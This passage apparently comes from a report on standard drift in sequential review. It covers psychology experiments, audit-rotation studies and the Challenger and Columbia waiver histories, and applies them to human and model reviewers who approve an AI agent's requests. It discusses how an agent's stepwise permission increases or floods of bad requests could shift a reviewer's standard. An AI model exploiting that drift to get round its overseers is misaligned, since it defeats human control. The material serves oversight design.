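Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked 76 people to approve or reject estimates of the money in pictured jars of pennies. To approve an estimate, a participant had to sign a statement that she honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. Each jar held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were correct for ten rounds, then jumped to about $14 in the eleventh. For the other half, they rose by roughly 40 cents a round and passed the 10% limit in the fourth round. From the eleventh round to the sixteenth, both groups received the same inflated estimates.

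Participants earned 4% of any estimate they approved, but the computer checked one approval in ten and fined them $5 if the estimate was outside the limit. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents against an average fine of 50 cents, so participants had almost no financial reason to do it. Over the last six rounds, people who had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of the estimates, while people who had seen the jump approved 24%.

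A second experiment, with 74 people, tested whether the gradual rise had changed what participants believed. After twelve rounds, they estimated the money themselves and were paid only for accurate answers. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the others guessed $10.23. The first group's beliefs had apparently shifted, but not nearly as far as the estimates they had been signing.

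In February 2025, Bazerman withdrew his support for the paper's claims. He wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report on the data behind their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study and that it did not confirm the original results. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data. The 2009 figures can't be used as evidence that gradual change affects reviewers, though a failed replication of one study doesn't prove that it has no effect.

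Research on people's own misconduct is not a good substitute for research on reviewers, and some of it conflicts with the idea that standards loosen gradually. PsyPost's *When ‘golden opportunity’ to bribe arises, it’s hard to pass up* (2017) describes four studies in which participants were more likely to pay a bribe when the chance came suddenly than when it developed gradually. Someone deciding whether to pay a bribe has different motives from someone deciding whether to approve another person's request, so these studies don't settle how a reviewer would behave.

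There is better evidence that a judge's standard depends on what else the judge has seen. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, ran seven experiments in which people sorted a long series of items into two groups. In the simplest, participants judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, was blue. After 200 dots, the experimenters made blue dots rarer for some participants. Those participants began to call dots blue that they would have called purple earlier, while those who kept seeing as many blue dots as before did not change.

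One of the experiments resembled a reviewer's work. Participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 proposed scientific studies, which other people had rated from very ethical to very unethical. After 96 proposals, some participants saw fewer clearly unethical ones. By the end, those participants rejected ambiguous proposals more often than they had at the start.

Rarer violations therefore made the judges stricter, so drift can tighten a standard as well as loosen it. If the same happens in a company, a reviewer may object to smaller and smaller faults as an agent improves, and the number of refusals could stay level while the agent's behaviour gets better.

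When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common instead of rarer, participants became less likely to call a given dot blue. They tested this on dots but not on the ethics proposals. If it also holds for requests, an agent that starts sending many bad requests could make its reviewer more tolerant of borderline ones, just when the original standard matters most.

In the coloured-dot versions of these experiments, the effect persisted when the experimenters told participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer, when they asked them to be consistent, and even when they paid them for consistency. Telling a reviewer to apply the policy exactly as last year may therefore not be enough to keep their judgement from shifting.

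Whether rare violations make judges stricter depends on what the judges find out about their mistakes. People who search for rare targets, such as weapons in X-rays of luggage, usually miss more of them, by contrast, as they become rarer. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tried to reconcile the two findings. Each participant judged 600 dots with feedback after each answer on whether it was right, and another 600 without feedback. In both halves, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots.

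As blue dots became rare, participants called more of the ambiguous dots blue without the messages, as Levari and colleagues had found, and fewer with the messages. The difference in direction was clear in the analysis of 51 people.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that someone who receives no feedback may notice that she is saying "blue" less often and compensate by saying it more. They suggest that someone who does receive feedback becomes more cautious about calling a dot blue, because more of her errors are false alarms as blue dots become scarce.

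A reviewer of invoices usually gets one-sided feedback. Suppliers complain within days if she holds up a genuine invoice, but a fraud she lets through may take months to surface, if it ever does. Most of the mistakes she hears about will therefore be unnecessary refusals, and the natural response is to refuse less. Lyu and colleagues told their participants about both kinds of error, so they did not test feedback this one-sided, but it should push a reviewer towards approval at least as strongly.

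They also found that habits formed with feedback could outlast it. In a second experiment, 48 people judged rounded and bumpy shapes, and those who had first worked with feedback did not widen their definition when it stopped. Similarly, if a company trains a new reviewer on real cases from a quiet period and corrects her after each one, she may learn to let borderline requests pass and keep doing so when the quiet period ends.

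None of these experiments replaced the judge partway through. A new judge would not have seen the sequence of requests that shifted the previous judge's standard, and so might start closer to the original standard. But the same mix of requests would then begin to influence the new judge, so the benefit might be brief unless the mix or the feedback also changed.

### Auditors and inspectors who return

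Field studies of auditors and inspectors address the question more directly, because some of these reviewers return to the same company for years while others are new to it. Researchers can compare what the two groups report, although they seldom decide who is assigned to which company.

Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied companies in China, where the partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after a set number of years. They counted audit adjustments, which are corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. Adjustments were more frequent in the new partner's first year, as one would expect if new partners catch errors that their predecessors had come to accept.

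They were also more frequent in the departing partner's last year. Freshness can't explain that, since this was the partner who knew the client best. More likely, a partner who expects a successor to go through the files wants to leave nothing embarrassing in them. If so, part of the benefit of rotation comes from the prospect of being checked, and a company would lose that part if the next reviewer never looked at earlier rulings. The evidence covers the years right around a handover, so it is of little use for judging whether accounts are better over a whole cycle. The audit firm also stays when the partner changes, which preserves much of the history that a contractor covering for a clerk would lack.

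In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when a member of the team had audited the factory before. Returning auditors may get used to a factory or become friendly with its managers, but the factory may also have fixed the problems they found last time. The number of reported violations alone isn't enough to tell which.

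The study also found that teams with less auditing experience or less training reported fewer violations. Experience and training therefore appeared to help auditors find problems, even though having visited the particular factory before appeared to hinder them. This favours rotating experienced reviewers between agents or programmes over bringing in beginners each time.

In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) compared FDA inspections of manufacturing plants with the plants' later product recalls, a measure that doesn't depend on an inspector's own report. They concluded that inspections worked less well when the same investigator kept returning to a plant. Recalls are also an imperfect measure, because they can come years after the fault and depend partly on how readily a company admits to a problem.

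The three studies agree that reviewers can find fewer problems at a site they have known for a long time. The laboratory work on gradual change can't currently support a claim that strong. But the three studies are limited as evidence about drift, because they measure how many problems reviewers find, not how the accepted standard changes over several handovers. An auditor new to a factory may find more violations of the current standard without knowing that the standard was higher ten years ago.

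### Fresh judgement and lost history

In the 2% model from the previous section, 35 approvals doubled the payment limit. If a company replaces its reviewer after every five approvals, each of seven reviewers approves a total rise of about 10%, and none sees the whole doubling. A single reviewer who stayed for all 35 would have seen it, but each increase would have been too small to bother about, and by the end she might have thought of $2,000 as normal. More frequent rotation gives reviewers less time to get used to a rising limit, but it also means each one sees less of the total rise.

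Whether a new reviewer helps depends on where the warning signs are. If a request plainly violates the policy and the reviewer has the policy at hand, a newcomer needs no history to refuse it and may be more willing to do so. Rotation is an obvious choice, for example, when reviewers of AI-written code have become used to approving one piece after another without careful review. But if each request looks fine and the problem is in the sequence, a newcomer will have trouble noticing it. Information about what earlier reviewers allowed and refused may then be available only to the agent or the team that runs it.

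When the old reviewer and the new one overlap, the new reviewer can learn the old one's reasons and doubts, but can also pick up bad habits. In MacNeil and Sherif's experiment, every newcomer joined three people who were already used to the group's estimates, which is how the range introduced by planted members survived after they had left. Replacing a reviewer without an overlap avoids this, but loses whatever the departing reviewer never wrote down.

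If a model reviewer retains nothing between calls, rotation is unusually complete, because each ruling effectively comes from a new reviewer with no fatigue or habits to overcome. That didn't help in October, because the list of permissions still supplied the $1,500 baseline.

Changing the order in which a new reviewer receives information might ease the trade-off. In July, the company could have given the contractor only the finance policy and the agent's request, asked for a provisional ruling, and then shown him the $1,200 permission with the clerk's reasons and her two refusals. He would first have compared $1,500 with $1,000. If he changed his mind after reading the rest, he would have had to say which part of the history persuaded him. This would take a few more minutes per request, and it would work only if the clerk had recorded her reasons and refusals before she went on leave.

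## Challenger: successive flight reviews and the O-ring seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel rocket boosters. Engineers had first found heat damage in a joint of this kind after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, and NASA reviewed the boosters before every launch. The reviewers put most of their reasons in writing, and a presidential commission chaired by William Rogers collected the paperwork. Readers can therefore follow one standard through four years of approvals and see what reviewers compared each new result with.

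### A joint that hot gas was not supposed to reach

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with fuel. Workers connected the cases at the launch site with *field joints*. The rim of one case fitted into a slot in the rim of the next, and two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter inch thick, ran around the joint to seal the gap. Putty lay between the burning fuel and the rings. At ignition, rising pressure was supposed to push the putty against a pocket of air, and the air would press the first ring, the primary, into the gap. The secondary ring was a backup. Another pair of rings sealed the joint between each booster and its nozzle.

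According to the Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986), neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. The design therefore assumed no erosion, and nobody had needed to decide how much erosion was acceptable. The written standard that applied to the joint came from a 1977 programme document, which required most flight systems to be *fail-safe*. This meant that the crew could still end the mission successfully after one failure in the system. A joint with a working backup ring would meet this requirement.

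Some engineers doubted that the backup ring worked. In 1977 Thiokol filled a test case with water under high pressure and found that the joint opened by up to 0.052 inch, although the original analysis had predicted that it would close. If the gap grew too wide, the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal. Thiokol did not expect the opening to cause significant problems, but Leon Ray, an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Ray drafted two further memos, which his branch chief signed and sent to superiors in 1978 and 1979. The commission found no reply to either.

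### Four levels of approval

Before each launch, NASA held a *Flight Readiness Review*. The Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* describes four levels, numbered from the top down:

- At Level IV, contractors such as Thiokol certified in writing that their parts were ready.
- At Level III, project managers at NASA's centres reviewed those certifications. Lawrence Mulloy ran the booster project at Marshall from November 1982.
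- At Level II, the manager of the whole shuttle programme, at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, received the projects' endorsements.
- At Level I, the associate administrator for space flight chaired a final review about two weeks before launch.

The boosters could go through as many as five briefings at Marshall before anyone at headquarters discussed them. Under NASA's manuals, reviewers at this middle stage were to reach "an independent judgment" about readiness and establish how the vehicle was configured, "particularly as it differs from previous missions". Focusing on changes is a good way to catch a newly introduced fault, but it makes the last flight the natural baseline.

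### From no contact to "allowable" erosion

After the second flight, STS-2, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eaten 0.053 inch into a primary ring in a field joint, the deepest erosion in any field-joint ring that NASA recovered before the accident. This first departure from the design assumption showed that the joint wasn't working as intended. But the reviewers for the next flight did not discuss the erosion at any level, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system, so nobody ruled on whether it was acceptable.

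In 1980 NASA classified the joint as Criticality 1R. The 1 meant that a failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, and the R, for "redundant", meant that the joint had a backup. After more tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted Ray's conclusion that the backup ring could stop working once pressure in the motor reached about 40% of its maximum, and they removed the R that December.

Thiokol still argued for keeping the joint, comparing it with the one in the Titan III, an Air Force rocket that had flown successfully with a single ring in each joint. The comparison made the shuttle's joint look better than it was, because tightly fitting insulation held back most of the gas in the Titan, while the shuttle's rings had to take the full pressure with only putty in front of them.

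Without a dependable backup, the joint no longer met the fail-safe requirement, so NASA needed a waiver to fly it. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed one on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth flight. He told the commission that he had relied on a 1980 review of the shuttle's design and that people regarded the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". That review came before both the first erosion and the tests that led NASA to stop classifying the joint as redundant. Glynn Lunney, then the Level II manager, had assumed that the backup would still work in most cases. Two other NASA managers said the purpose of the waiver was to let the sixth flight go ahead, which Weeks denied.

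Even with the waiver on record, many people still treated the joint as if it had a backup. The Rogers Commission's *The Silent Safety Program* reports that most problem reports from Thiokol and Marshall kept the old 1R label. Marshall's tracking system still showed that label five weeks after the accident.

Reviewers began to discuss erosion regularly after the tenth flight, 41-B, in February 1984, when a field-joint O-ring lost 0.040 inch and a nozzle O-ring lost 0.039 inch. Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inch from a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring missing 0.095 inch, more than that maximum, had sealed at about three times the pressure of a working motor. Marshall therefore concluded in its problem report that the erosion was no reason to delay future launches.

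Reviewers now had a number above zero to compare damage with. The calculated worst case left a margin of 0.005 inch, or about 5%. Mulloy later told the commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half. He was comparing the deepest erosion found in a field joint, 0.053 inch, with another test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inch missing. His questioner replied that the flight reviews had relied on the narrower margin.

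In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman objected to the calculation itself. It used a curve fitted to data on a similar material to estimate how much rubber would erode, and some data points were twice the value on the curve. Erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising, so a 5% margin meant very little.

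The Level I reviewers approved the next flight, 41-C, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". Headquarters also asked Mulloy for a formal review of the seals, but classed the request as outside the flight review, so the shuttle could keep flying. The answer was due by the end of May 1984 but came in August 1985, after the shuttle had flown nine more times.

The Rogers Commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems* also traces a change in vocabulary through the briefing charts. Marshall's reviewers first discussed "acceptable" erosion in March 1984. By September, after damage on two more flights, Mulloy called it "allowable" in his charts.

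The fifteenth flight, 51-C, took off in January 1985 with its joints at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest so far. Hot gas got past the primary ring in two field joints, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, testified that the grease between the rings was black "just like coal". In a presentation at Marshall, Thiokol noted that low temperature made such leaks more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way. Thiokol concluded that the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable", and in a later version described the damage as consistent with the existing erosion data.

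By the time this analysis reached Level I, an 18-page briefing had been cut to one page. That page described the damage as an acceptable risk because of "limited exposure and redundancy", cited the review for 41-C, and omitted temperature. It thus used the previous March's approval to justify a new one. The claim of redundancy also relied on a backup that NASA had officially stopped counting on two years earlier.

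### A launch constraint and six waivers

In June 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from the seventeenth flight, 51-B. The primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inch and had apparently never sealed. The secondary ring had held but had eroded by 0.032 inch. In February, a Marshall review had projected maximum erosion of 0.070 inch for the primary ring in a nozzle joint and 0.004 inch for the secondary. In the Online Ethics Center's *Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect*, an engineer writes that he feared that if the same thing happened in a field joint, the secondary ring could fail too, especially in cold weather.

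Nobody could describe this erosion as consistent with experience. Mulloy and Thiokol blamed it on a faulty leak test. Before each flight, technicians checked for leaks by pumping air into the space between the two rings. They had tested this joint at 100 pounds per square inch (psi), a pressure at which the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing. At 200 psi, the air would blow through the putty and expose a bad ring. At the Level I review on July 2, Mulloy presented the problem as closed because future nozzle joints would get the stronger test. His charts did not show that the erosion was more than twice the predicted maximum.

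Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, later asked Mulloy why the failure of a calculation for a nozzle joint hadn't cast doubt on the same kind of calculation for the field joints. He answered that technicians were already testing the field joints at 200 psi.

Both organisations knew that the stronger test blew holes in the putty, and that those holes gave hot gas a path to the rings. By the July review, four nozzle joints had flown after a test at 200 psi, and all four had erosion.

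While the Level I reviewers heard that the problem was closed, Marshall kept it open in its own tracking system and attached a *launch constraint*. By Marshall's definition, such a problem should hold up launches until somebody fixes it or gives sufficient reason to believe that it won't occur on the next flight. Mulloy imposed the constraint and also had the authority to waive it. He did so for six flights in a row, from 51-F in July 1985 to 61-C in January 1986. (The constraint arose from the nozzle joint. Marshall's report on field-joint erosion carried no such constraint, although a field joint would destroy Challenger.)

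Mulloy testified that, for each flight, he checked whether the latest damage was "within our experience base" and whether the earlier analysis still held. But that base grew with every flight that came back, so once the worst damage on record was accepted, nearly any later damage would fall within it. In October 1985, a nozzle O-ring on 61-A lost 0.075 inch, more than the 0.070 inch maximum Marshall had projected in February but far less than the 0.171 inch lost on 51-B. Mulloy reported it to Level I as "Within previously accepted experience".

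By December, Marshall wanted to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell of Thiokol listed 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems, though his company was still testing ways to fix them. When Rogers asked why, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's system listed the problem as closed on January 23, 1986, five days before the launch.

Mulloy testified that the entry declaring the problem closed was a mistake and that he had waived the constraint for Challenger as well. The commission found no record of that seventh waiver. Mulloy also blamed the entry for the failure to raise the constraint in Challenger's readiness review. The dates make that explanation doubtful, because the Level I review took place on January 15, eight days before the entry, when the system showed only that Thiokol had asked for closure.

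### What the flight table shows

The commission's record of ring damage covers the 24 flights before Challenger's last. The boosters from the fourth flight sank, and nine flights had no damage or leakage in either the field joints or the nozzle joints. For each of the other 14, the table gives the deepest erosion of a primary ring in each type of joint. "Soot" means gas got past a primary ring.

| Flight | Field joints | Nozzle joints | What Level I reviewers heard afterwards |
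|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (STS-2) | 0.053 in | none | nothing |
| 6 (STS-6) | none | heat only | nothing |
| 10 (41-B) | 0.040 in | 0.039 in | erosion "acceptable" |
| 11 (41-C) | heat only | 0.034 in | nothing |
| 12 (41-D) | 0.028 in | 0.046 in, soot | erosion "allowable" |
| 15 (51-C) | 0.038 in, soot | soot | "acceptable risk" |
| 16 (51-D) | none | 0.068 in | nothing |
| 17 (51-B) | none | 0.171 in, soot | problem closed |
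| 18 (51-G) | none | 0.023 in, soot | nothing |
| 19 (51-F) | none | heat only | no ring damage |
| 20 (51-I) | none | 0.064 in | "within experience base" |
| 22 (61-A) | soot | 0.075 in | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 23 (61-B) | none | 0.039 in, soot | no anomalies |
| 24 (61-C) | 0.004 in | 0.011 in, soot | no anomalies |

(For 61-A, the commission's main text states that nobody mentioned the damage at the next Level I review, but its appendix quotes the briefing on the nozzle erosion.)

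Joint problems became much more common after the ninth flight. Two of the eight earlier flights with recovered boosters had a problem in at least one of the two types of joint, compared with 12 of the next 15.

The commission overstates the change in field joints relative to its own table. It states that more than half of the missions from the tenth onward had field-joint erosion or leakage, but the table lists field-joint problems on only six of 15 (40%), and one of those six had only heat effects. Adding Challenger makes seven of 16, still less than half. More than half of the missions had problems when field and nozzle joints are counted together, but only because nozzle joints had problems on all 12 affected flights. Field-joint damage still became more common, since only one of the eight earlier flights had it.

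The commission's leading explanation for the change is that NASA raised the leak-test pressure on field joints to 200 psi for the tenth flight. The nozzle joints support this explanation, since the table shows problems with them on one of seven examined flights at 50 psi, five of eight at 100 psi and seven of eight at 200 psi. But around the same time NASA also changed the putty and its layout, stopped inspecting the rings at the launch site, reused more motor cases and brought in a new assembly contractor, so the timing alone can't separate these possible causes.

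The table looks quite different from the series of 2% steps in the payment example. Damage became more frequent, and reviewers accepted more kinds of it. They first accepted erosion of a primary ring, then gas leaking past it and heat on the secondary ring, and finally, in a nozzle joint, erosion of the secondary ring itself. But in field joints, the first erosion was the deepest and the last was the shallowest, so a reviewer who plotted only depth might have thought the joint was improving.

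Nobody at NASA put these results together before the accident. The commission found "little or no trend analysis" of the ring problems, although this was a standard part of the safety staff's work. Wiley Bunn, who directed reliability and quality assurance at Marshall, agreed that his staff already had the figures and only needed to assemble them. "Had we done that, the data just jumps off the page at you," he said. It would not have been difficult, because the same table is enough to draw a control chart, a standard plot for telling a real change in a rate from chance.

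### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected overnight temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit. Thiokol's engineers recommended delaying the launch until the O-rings had reached at least 53 degrees. Even these engineers based their limit on conditions NASA had already accepted. The limit came from 51-C, the coldest previous flight, which also had the worst leakage past the rings.

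Marshall's managers challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then held a separate discussion, overruled their engineers and recommended launch. One of their arguments was that a primary ring could erode three times as deeply as in the previous worst case and still seal.

Feynman thought this misused the term "safety factor". If a crack runs a third of the way through a bridge's beam under the expected load, the design has failed, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack at all. Engineers don't say that the bridge has a safety factor of three. He was judging the O-rings by the original expectation that they wouldn't erode, which was no longer part of the argument by 1986.

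The participants looked at past damage and temperature, but they compared only the flights with damage, which had taken place at 53 to 75 degrees and showed no pattern. Including the undamaged flights shows that damage was more common at lower temperatures. All four flights at 63 degrees or below had field-joint damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above.

That comparison leaves out the nozzle joints. If they are included, ten of the 19 warmer flights with recovered boosters had problems, so the contrast is weaker. But there was no experience near 31 degrees, the temperature the commission gives for Challenger's joints. In a Thiokol laboratory test at 50 degrees, a squeezed ring had failed to spring back into contact within ten minutes.

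### What reached the top two levels

Jesse Moore, who chaired the Level I review, and Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager, did not know about the launch constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers. Marshall had not reported the constraint to Level II, although the commission cites a written rule requiring project offices to do so.

Level II had also lost other ways it might have seen the pattern. Until 1983, Level III had to report all problems and trends to Level II except those involving hardware that wasn't critical to flight. That March, the same month as the waiver, a revised rule removed flight-safety problems and problem trends from these reports. Johnson's own director of safety had proposed the change, and later explained that the old reports weren't productive now that NASA considered the shuttle operational. None of Marshall's monthly problem reports from 1984 and 1985 went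 to Level II management. A safety contractor at Johnson received a statistical summary without descriptions of the problems.

A separate system required each project to log anomalies from every flight and send them to Level II for formal closure. Aldrich found from those records after the accident that the booster project had not classed ring erosion as an anomaly, so there was no chain of reports from one flight to the next. Accepting the damage had also removed it from the system that might have shown how often it occurred.

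Headquarters received the full history once, outside the flight reviews, when Thiokol and Marshall presented a list of every known case of erosion in August 1985. The briefing described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as "most critical", but it recommended continuing to fly as long as technicians leak-tested all the joints at 200 psi. The shuttle flew eight days after the briefing, which the commission later concluded was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight.

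### Two explanations

The commission called the launch decision flawed and put much of the blame on poor communication. It found that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and judged that a launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts. It also thought NASA had accepted growing risk, apparently because officials "got away with it last time".

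Vaughan, in *System Effects*, considers this account too focused on individual managers. Normalization of deviance is the first of three parts of her explanation. Each decision to fly made sense to the people involved, because the signs of danger were easy to misread. Some were mixed, with damage on one flight and little or none on the next. Others were weak, because the circumstances behind them looked too unusual to recur. The rest became routine through repetition.

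The flight table contains plausible examples of each. Two clean flights followed the damage on 41-D. In its briefing, Thiokol described the cold before 51-C as the worst temperature change in Florida's history, which made a repeat seem unlikely. From 51-D onward, nozzle damage occurred on almost every flight.

Vaughan calls the second part of her explanation the *culture of production*. NASA depended on annual funding from Congress and had to keep to a schedule. It grounded the shuttle for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but would not stop flights for a full study of an ambiguous problem that the vehicle seemed to tolerate. Following every procedure also reassured people that they had done all they could for safety.

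The third part, structural secrecy, operated through the levels of review. Senior reviewers had to rely on the project's own engineers for data and analysis. When the engineers concluded that a flight was safe, their conclusion went up through the levels and became the starting point for the next assessment. Vaughan writes that instead of reversing the pattern, "Flight Readiness Review ratified it".

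The August 1985 briefing supports her against the commission on an important point. Headquarters officials saw the history of erosion along with a recommendation to keep flying, and they kept flying. More information might not have changed their decision if it had come with the same recommendation.

But her claim that everyone at the agency knew about the problem goes too far. John Young, the chief astronaut, called the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". Moore and Aldrich didn't know the facts most likely to have alarmed them, including the constraint and Thiokol's concern about cold. If the commission is right about the reporting rule, Marshall's failure to pass on the constraint was an ordinary breach of procedure, and an account based on people following the rules doesn't explain it.

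Both explanations also start from the part that failed, where hindsight is strongest. Feynman tried to avoid this by examining the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. As far as he could tell, the original rule allowed an engine to run for a given time only if two test engines had each run for twice that time without failure. NASA then applied the rule to separate components instead of whole engines. For one set of turbine blades, it dropped the factor of two and set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. Finally, it stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a complete break, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

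So the same kind of loosening took place in a different machine, without an accident to draw attention to it. Feynman allowed that the last change might be justified if cracks always grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them between flights, but he objected that nobody had shown this.

### Layers of review and rotation

Challenger is a poor example of standards loosening because reviewers changed. Mulloy issued all six waivers himself, and he had run the booster project since before the first one in 1983. Boisjoly, Russell and other Thiokol engineers also worked on the problem for years. Because these people knew the seals' history better than anyone else, unfamiliarity with it can't explain their rulings.

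The officials above them had changed by the time of the accident. Aldrich held the Level II post that Lunney had held when he took part in the 1983 waiver. At Level I, Moore had succeeded James Abrahamson, who wrote to Marshall in January 1984 that NASA was flying motors it didn't fully understand. Aldrich and Moore therefore took over a joint whose main exception someone else had already granted, much as the contractor took over the $1,200 permission. The turnover may have made it easier for them to miss the change, but the commission doesn't present it as a cause, and more experienced officials would still have received the same one-page summaries.

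The sequence of flight results was lost mainly in reporting between management levels. Mulloy could see it but judged each flight against the damage he had already accepted. Moore and Aldrich might have judged it differently, but they saw isolated results that the project had already labelled acceptable. Keeping the same people in all three jobs would not have fixed this unless someone had also sent the whole series upwards, along with the original expectation that there would be no damage.

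## Columbia: the same pattern with anomaly tracking in place

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven people on board. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the front edge of the left wing. Foam had been coming off the tank since the first shuttle flight in 1981. Before Challenger, NASA's reviewers had largely lacked a database for tracking anomalies from flight to flight. By 2003 NASA had one, but its reviewers still accepted the foam loss much as their predecessors had accepted the O-ring damage.

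### Reforms that wore away

NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after Challenger. The Rogers Commission told the agency to record its Flight Readiness Reviews. Vaughan, who later worked on the staff of the Columbia investigation, lists other changes. NASA began trend analysis and set up data systems to log all anomalies so that staff could follow a problem over time. Working engineers, who had attended only the lower-level reviews, could now take part in reviews at every level. Astronauts joined the final review and signed the authorisation to launch. The managers responsible for the Challenger decision transferred or retired early.

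The commission had also wanted a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office in July 1986 but limited it to policy. Each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director and got most of their funding from the projects they checked. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), Congress's auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, and NASA never changed it.

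Some of the other reforms did not last. The shuttle programme lost 40% of its purchasing power over a decade. NASA cut its safety staff again and handed more of the checking to contractors, and trend analysis deteriorated. Vaughan thinks the usual explanation, that people forget an accident as time passes, neglects the budget decisions of the White House and Congress, which NASA could not control.

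In 1999 a review team commissioned by NASA warned that the programme was using past success to justify accepting more risk, and that its systems for tracking problems and waivers were deficient. By the time of the accident, 3,233 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew were flying under waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

### A tank that was not supposed to shed debris

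The tank held liquid oxygen and liquid hydrogen, with the hydrogen at minus 423 degrees Fahrenheit. Foam kept ice from forming on the outside of the tank, where it could fall and damage the orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle that carried the crew. Workers shaped thicker foam by hand at the two *bipod ramps*, near the front of the tank where the orbiter was attached.

The original standard allowed no debris from the tank's critical zone beyond normal surface wear caused by heating. The orbiter's heat shield had to withstand only impacts below 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a penny dropped from one foot.

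After the first flight, technicians replaced more than 300 of Columbia's heat-shield tiles. Engineers said they would have had a hard time clearing the flight if they had known about the debris in advance. But NASA had expected some tile damage from launch and re-entry and had budgeted for repairs, so the foam damage seemed like the kind it had planned for. In 1986 Arnold Aldrich even cited foam as an example of good risk management in his testimony to the Rogers Commission.

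NASA had a formal category for such events. When the programme's control board declared an *in-flight anomaly*, someone had to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it didn't threaten the vehicle or crew. The table gives the known losses of foam from the left bipod ramp. (Mission numbers don't follow launch order.)

| Flight | Missing foam | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 × 12 in | anomaly, closed after repairs to the orbiter |
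| STS-32R, January 1990 | edge of a gap up to 28 in wide | anomaly, closed after engineers made vent holes in the foam |
| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 × 10 in | two anomalies, closed on different grounds |
| STS-52, October 1992 | 8 × 4 in | none, because nobody noticed |
| STS-62, March 1994 | 1 × 3 in | none, because nobody noticed |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 12 × 5 × 4 in | assigned "action", no anomaly |
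| STS-107, January 2003 | about 1,200 cubic inches | anomaly |

Reviewers closed the STS-7 anomaly with documents that described the repairs to the orbiter but did not mention stopping the foam from coming off. STS-50 came back with the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One office closed that case as an "accepted flight risk", and the tank project closed it as "not considered a flight or safety issue".

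NASA defined these labels differently. An event labeled "no safety-of-flight issue" posed no threat, while an "accepted risk" was a real threat arising from circumstances unlikely to recur. Foam loss hardly fits the definition of an accepted risk, since photographs show it on 65 of the 79 missions with imagery.

NASA had reacted more strongly to debris in December 1988, when part of a booster's nose cap hit the orbiter Atlantis on STS-27R. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. After landing, engineers counted 707 marks and found a tile missing. The commander thought a thick aluminium plate under the missing tile might have kept the heat from burning through. The investigators recommended eliminating sources of debris and keeping more detailed records to make trends easier to follow.

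By 1990 reviewers were calling foam a "turnaround" issue, meaning it affected how long repairs took between flights. In March 1992 NASA for the first time launched a mission before closing the foam anomaly from the previous one. The following year, reviewers closed foam anomalies partly because they considered them *in-family*, or within what NASA had already experienced and believed it understood.

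Unusual debris damage could still alarm reviewers. When STS-87 returned in 1997 with 109 marks larger than an inch, they classed the damage as out-of-family, and engineers tried fixes over the next nine missions. The control board closed the case once shedding from the affected part of the tank had fallen to an "acceptable level". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observes that this was only the level of earlier flights. After three years of work, the program was no closer to its original standard of no debris than it had been before STS-87.

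### What the photographs could show

The record of foam loss was incomplete. Spaceflight Now's compilation, *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, notes that 30% of the 113 missions lacked enough imagery to tell whether any foam had come off. For the left bipod ramp, usable images from 72 missions showed seven losses, or about one in ten. NASA found two of the seven only after the Board asked it to review all the pictures again. Images of the right ramp from 66 flights showed no losses. NASA could not explain the difference, but the Board suggests that the tank's liquid oxygen line may have partly shielded the right ramp from the airflow.

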